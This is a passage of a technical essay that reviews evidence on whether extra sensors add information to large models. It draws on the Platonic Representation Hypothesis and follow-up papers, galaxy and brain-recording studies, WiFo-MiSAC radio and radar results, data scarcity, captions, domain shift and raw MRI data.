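*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different modalities are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Like the LessWrong essay, it uses the image of Plato's cave. In the essay, the prisoners need more senses to understand the world, whereas in the paper, prisoners who study different shadows for long enough form the same idea of what casts them. If this were entirely true, a new sense would mostly teach a large model what it could have worked out from text and photographs.

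One argument is that few ways of representing the world work for many tasks at once, so models that have to solve more tasks have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to find the best option, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia pictures with captions. A vision model turns the pictures into embeddings, and a language model trained only on text does the same for the captions. For each picture, software lists the ten pictures with the most similar embeddings. It then lists the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption, and counts how many items are on both lists:

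score = items on both lists / 10

The final score is the average over all the pictures. With 1,024 pictures, two random lists would share about 1% of their items. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

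*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures to choose from, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Both models may pick the only other car when the collection is small, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

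*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues' own results partly support this. When they let the neighbour lists grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. But on the strict test, two vision models or two language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 when compared with each other. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

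Unrelated models can also appear similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models score higher on some measures just because their embeddings are longer. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to compare, which can raise their best score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and measuring how much agreement remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but models still agreed on which items are neighbours.

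It is also unclear whether agreement will keep rising. Koepke and colleagues measured language models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that agreement levelled off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though it stays well below the agreement between two models of the same modality.

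### Galaxies in infrared and brains watching television

Most of this evidence is about photographs and text. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how models represent the same galaxies in visible-light images, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which show how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. Most of the models had trained on everyday pictures.

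Models that were better at estimating a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation from visible light were also better at estimating them from infrared. The better models also matched more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar, even between images and spectra. This supports a limited form of convergence in how models represent galaxies.

The instruments still recorded different information. Infrared light passes through dust more easily and mainly shows the mass of stars that already exist, while visible and ultraviolet light show recent star formation. As astronomers would expect, the models estimated mass and distance better from infrared and star formation better from visible light. Two models can therefore arrange galaxies similarly even though each lacks information that the other's telescope recorded.

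The evidence from brain waves is weaker. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of six people watching the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. It compared 14 brain-wave models with vision models given the programme's pictures and language models given written descriptions of its scenes. The brain-wave models that best estimated standard features of the signal also agreed most with each other. Better brain-wave models agreed more with language models on a measure of overall arrangement, but not consistently on a measure of neighbours. Agreement with vision models did not rise consistently on either measure.

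As a control, Waehner and colleagues shifted one recording in time against the other. The shift breaks the link between the brain activity and the scene but keeps each recording smooth, so moments close together in time still look alike. Agreement on neighbours was only modestly higher without the shift. The study included too few people and models to show much about whether brain waves and language lead to the same picture of the world.

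Huh and colleagues explain why convergence doesn't make a sensor redundant. Their mathematical argument assumes that every observation contains all the information about the event behind it. A photograph of the closed boxes breaks this assumption, because it looks the same whichever box is full. They suggest that two models can then agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to think that training on a new sense may teach a model little about the world in general, but not a reason to omit the sensor when the model is used.

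### What a radar adds to a radio signal

A more direct way to measure how much a sensor repeats a model's other inputs is to add it and see whether the model's errors fall. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for mobile phone networks in *WiFo-MiSAC*. A radio signal travelling between a phone and a base station bounces off buildings and cars, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The base station needs information about this pattern, called the *channel*, to send data efficiently. Their model can use radio measurements alone or combine them with data from a radar at the base station and a map of the surroundings.

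The model has two tasks here. In prediction, it gets the channel for some frequencies and predicts it for the next ones. In estimation, it gets a noisy reading at every fourth frequency and fills in the rest. The scores below are squared errors relative to the strength of the channel, in decibels. Lower is better, and a score of −20 dB means an error of 1%. A link is one pairing of a base station with a phone's route.

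| Task and place | Radio only | With radar and map | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, city crossroads, links from training | −18.2 dB | −18.6 dB | 8% |
| Prediction, campus, new links | −18.2 dB | −19.2 dB | 20% |
| Estimation, campus, links from training | −19.3 dB | −22.2 dB | 49% |
| Estimation, campus, new links | −12.0 dB | −17.5 dB | 72% |

At the crossroads, the radar and map are almost redundant because the radio signal has already bounced off the buildings they describe, and the model can work out most of what it needs from that signal. On new campus links, the radio readings leave much more uncertain, so the radar and map help a great deal. Their redundancy therefore depends on the task and on what the other inputs leave out.

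The last row also shows that a model can leave much of a sensor's information unused. Seven other models in the comparison received the same radar and map on the new campus links and scored between −8.9 and −15.8 dB. The sensors allowed −17.5 dB or better, so the shortfall must come from the models.

Radar and maps may also matter more in training than in use. Liu and colleagues trained a control model with the same basic design on radio data alone. Given only radio as input, the control scored −11.5 dB on prediction at the crossroads, and WiFo-MiSAC scored −18.2 dB. WiFo-MiSAC, which had trained with the extra modalities, therefore had 79% less squared error, a far larger gain than the 8% from having those modalities in use. On estimation at the same crossroads, the two models differed by only 0.8 dB, so the benefit of training with them also depends on the task.

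### Forty radio links and 400 million captions

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. WiFo-MiSAC's dataset has a little over 200,000 sets of matching radio, radar and map data, or about one for every 2,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

The real gap is wider because the 200,000 sets come from only 40 links. Each link supplies thousands of moments along one phone's route, in two versions with different frequency ranges. Training used only 27 of the links. A model can learn from these recordings how a channel changes as someone walks past a building, but the recordings include few different buildings.

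Other sensors, such as UniSense's gas detectors, have even less data. *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (Radwan, Yildirim and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of accessible datasets among the field's main problems. Not every field is short of data, though, since satellite archives are huge and sleep clinics record the heart, brain and breathing together.

With too little training, a second sensor can even do harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model had to estimate the distance between a transmitter and a receiver:

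| Model | Radar only | Radio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.47 m | 1.24 m | 1.48 m |
| WiFo-MiSAC, pretrained | 0.45 m | 0.53 m | 0.38 m |

The model trained from scratch did three times worse with both signals than with radar alone, whereas an ideal model would have done no worse, because it could ignore the radio signal. The pretrained model was more accurate with both signals than with either one alone. More data may not always prevent such failures, because modalities can compete during training. Liang lists *modality collapse*, in which a model relies on one dominant modality and ignores the rest, as a known problem.

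Simulation is the best remedy for the shortage. All of WiFo-MiSAC's complete sets and radio pretraining data come from simulated scenes, yet the pretraining helped with real measurements. Liu and colleagues adapted the model to locate a transmitter, using 1,000 labelled examples from Dichasus, a collection of real radio recordings. Its typical error was 0.85 m indoors and 2.09 m outdoors, compared with 1.37 m and 3.05 m for a model trained from scratch. On real radar recordings, pretraining improved accuracy in choosing the best direction for a radio beam by only 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

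Simulation works for radio because engineers know how radio waves reflect. The simulator can compute the right echoes from a map and a moving car, as OmniSenMo's does for a moving body. Nobody could write a simulator for the smell of early Parkinson's disease without already knowing which molecules the disease changes and by how much. Simulated data can therefore teach a model to use a well-understood signal, but it can't replace real recordings when the aim is to discover something new.

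Models can also learn from incomplete recordings. Two of the places in Liu and colleagues' dataset have no radar data, and the real radar recordings have no matching radio data or map. WiFo-MiSAC still trained on them by filling in hidden parts of whatever data each one had.

### What captions leave out

Many models learn about a sensor from captions, which connect its readings to a language model. Suppose a thermal camera records a cabinet with 12 fuses, one of them 6°C warmer than the others because of a loose contact. The caption says, "A metal cabinet with a row of warm fuses." An encoder can match the image to this caption without representing the temperature difference between the fuses, as with ImageBind's photographs and the hot pipe.

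Longer captions close only part of the gap between language models and vision models. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought the two closer, but when Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. One of their measures was how closely two models agree when ranking all pairs of pictures by similarity. With long captions, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement that two vision models reach.

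This is only indirect evidence about sensors. It shows that language models organise descriptions differently from how vision models organise pictures, even when the descriptions are long, but not how much an encoder loses by training on captions. Huh and colleagues point out that CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, learns mainly what the two share but still does very well on purely visual tasks. People have described photographs in so many ways that captions cover most of what anyone wants to know about them. Thermal images have far fewer descriptions, and radar echoes have almost none.

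Captions also help, as they did in UniSense's training. They limit the gains only if they are the sole source of training and the answer is something they don't mention.

One alternative is *self-supervision*, in which a model learns from the sensor's data without labels. In training, WiFo-MiSAC typically had to reconstruct between 10 and 50% of its input, which was hidden from it. It can only do this well if it keeps details of the signal that nobody would put in a caption. With the fuses, a model might have to reconstruct the temperature of a hidden cable. Retaining information about the fuse's temperature would help, because heat spreads from the loose contact into the cable. But a model may still drop a detail that has no connection with the rest of the image, because it doesn't help to fill any gap.

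A more direct solution is to train on physical outcomes, like SleepFM's diagnoses or the blood tests in the potassium example. An electricity company could record which fuses failed within a month of each thermal image and train a model to predict the failures. Training would then reward the model for keeping the 6°C difference. But a model learns about only one question from each kind of outcome.

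### Moving to another room

A Wi-Fi receiver picks up the sum of the waves that arrive by every path, including those that bounce off the walls and furniture. Suppose the waves from the room add up to a strength of 10, and a person's body reflects a wave of strength 1. When the two are in step, the receiver measures 11. If the person then moves a few centimetres and the waves fall out of step, it measures 9.

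In another room, the waves from the walls may arrive half a cycle later. The same movement now strengthens the signal, changing the reading from 9 to 11. A model that learned in the first room that this movement weakens the signal will be wrong in the second.

The size of the loss varies. In *RePos*, the average joint error was about three times as large in new rooms, although some of that gap may come from a change of dataset. For RadPose, the error rose by only about 16% in new places.

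A model's lower score in a new place isn't always due to the place being new. On the campus, when WiFo-MiSAC used radio alone for estimation, its error rose from 1.2% on the links from training to 6.3% on new ones. But Channelformer, a specialised model that Liu and colleagues trained separately for each dataset, also had a much higher error on the new links, 19.6% instead of 2.0%. It had trained on data from those links, so they must be harder in themselves. At another site, a fork in a suburban road, WiFo-MiSAC was slightly more accurate on new links than on those from training. Researchers can check whether a new place is harder by also training a model there, but few of the radar and Wi-Fi results come with such a check.

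Several things reduce the loss:

- Information about the new place helps. On the new campus links, the radar and map cut WiFo-MiSAC's error from 6.3% to 1.8%.
- A small number of labels from the new place can go a long way if the model has pretrained on many others, as the 1,000 examples from Dichasus did.
- Recording in many places, as RF-Pose's developers did, teaches a model which parts of a signal come from the room.
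- Describing a pose relative to the body or the radio, rather than to a camera, prevents a model from learning where the camera stood.

Radwan and colleagues found that self-supervised training on unlabelled recordings performed about as well as training with labels when the test data came from the same setting, especially when labels were few. It worked less well when they moved a model to a different task, which they attribute partly to differences between environments and to the quality of the data.

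Changing the device, such as using a different hospital scanner, can disrupt a model as much as changing the room. WiFo-MiSAC trained on data from simulated base stations with 32 to 128 antennas and several frequency bands so that it wouldn't depend on a single configuration. Most types of sensor don't yet have data from that many configurations.

### Measurements turned into pictures

In Donoghue's MRI example, the image radiologists usually get leaves out the signal's phase. Two points with the same signal strength but different phases look identical in that image, so a model could tell them apart only from clues in the surrounding tissue.

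The phase can distinguish calcium deposits from old bleeding. Both look dark on some common types of scan, but they shift the phase in opposite directions. Radiologists already know this and can ask for an image that shows the phase, so they don't need a model that works with raw data. To improve on what they can already do, a model would have to find something in the phase that nobody has thought to display.

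Raw measurements are also harder to learn from. In k-space, each number depends on every point in the image (65,536 points for a 256 × 256 image), so a small tumour slightly changes all the numbers instead of appearing in one place. A model would first have to learn something like the Fourier transform, which the scanner's software already performs without losing information. For most purposes, it would be better to keep that step and give the model both the strength and the phase of the signal at each point in the image.

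The fair test is to train the same network on the same patients, once with k-space data or full images and once with ordinary pictures, and compare the diagnoses. Donoghue's example gives a physical reason to expect a gain but doesn't measure it. OmniVLA's weaker results with "raw" heatmaps don't show whether unprocessed data would help, since beamforming had already processed the heatmaps.

Engineers also simplify data to suit their models. Borrell and colleagues used three of the five colour bands from their visible-light telescope, because most of their models accept only three-channel images. Liu and colleagues turned each radar recording into two small maps, one of distance and direction and the other of distance and speed. Suppose two similar cars are both 20 m away, and one is approaching from the left while the other is driving away on the right. The first map shows a car on each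 side, and the second shows one approaching and one receding, but only the full recording shows which car is approaching.

Liu and colleagues had good reasons to use the maps, which are stable and take up much less of the model's input, but they didn't test what the full recording would have added. Simplified data can be better for a model with few training examples, even though it contains less information, as with denoising in Turgeman and Tirer's experiments. The case for raw data should therefore get stronger as datasets grow.

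### Which limits will last?

The table ranks the five limits by the strength of the evidence for them:

| Limit | Evidence | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| New places and devices | Strong, with losses measured in several systems | Shrinks as training covers more places and devices |
| Scarce paired data | Strong for the shortage, moderate for its effects | Shrinks with recordings and, for well-understood signals, with simulation |
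| Redundancy | Moderate, since measured gains run from 8 to 72% | Permanent for a given task and set of inputs |
| Captions | Indirect | Remains with more captions of the same kind, but other training targets avoid it |
| Pictures made for people | Weak, with a clear mechanism but no measured loss in diagnosis | Permanent for archives that kept only the pictures, avoidable in new recordings |

The top two problems, changes of place and the shortage of data, rank close together and are partly the same problem. A model that has trained in 27 places would probably do better in a new one if it had trained in 27,000. Changes of place rank first because several teams have measured the loss directly, even if harder test conditions explain part of it. The evidence for the shortage of data is mostly a count of recordings and a few comparisons between pretrained models and models trained from scratch.

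Redundancy is the only one of the five causes that better engineering can't remove. If the radio signal already contains everything the radar would add about the answer, more training will only make the radar less useful, because the model will get better at extracting that information from the radio signal. But researchers have to establish this redundancy separately for each task. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't establish it in general, because it makes an exception for information that only one of the inputs contains.
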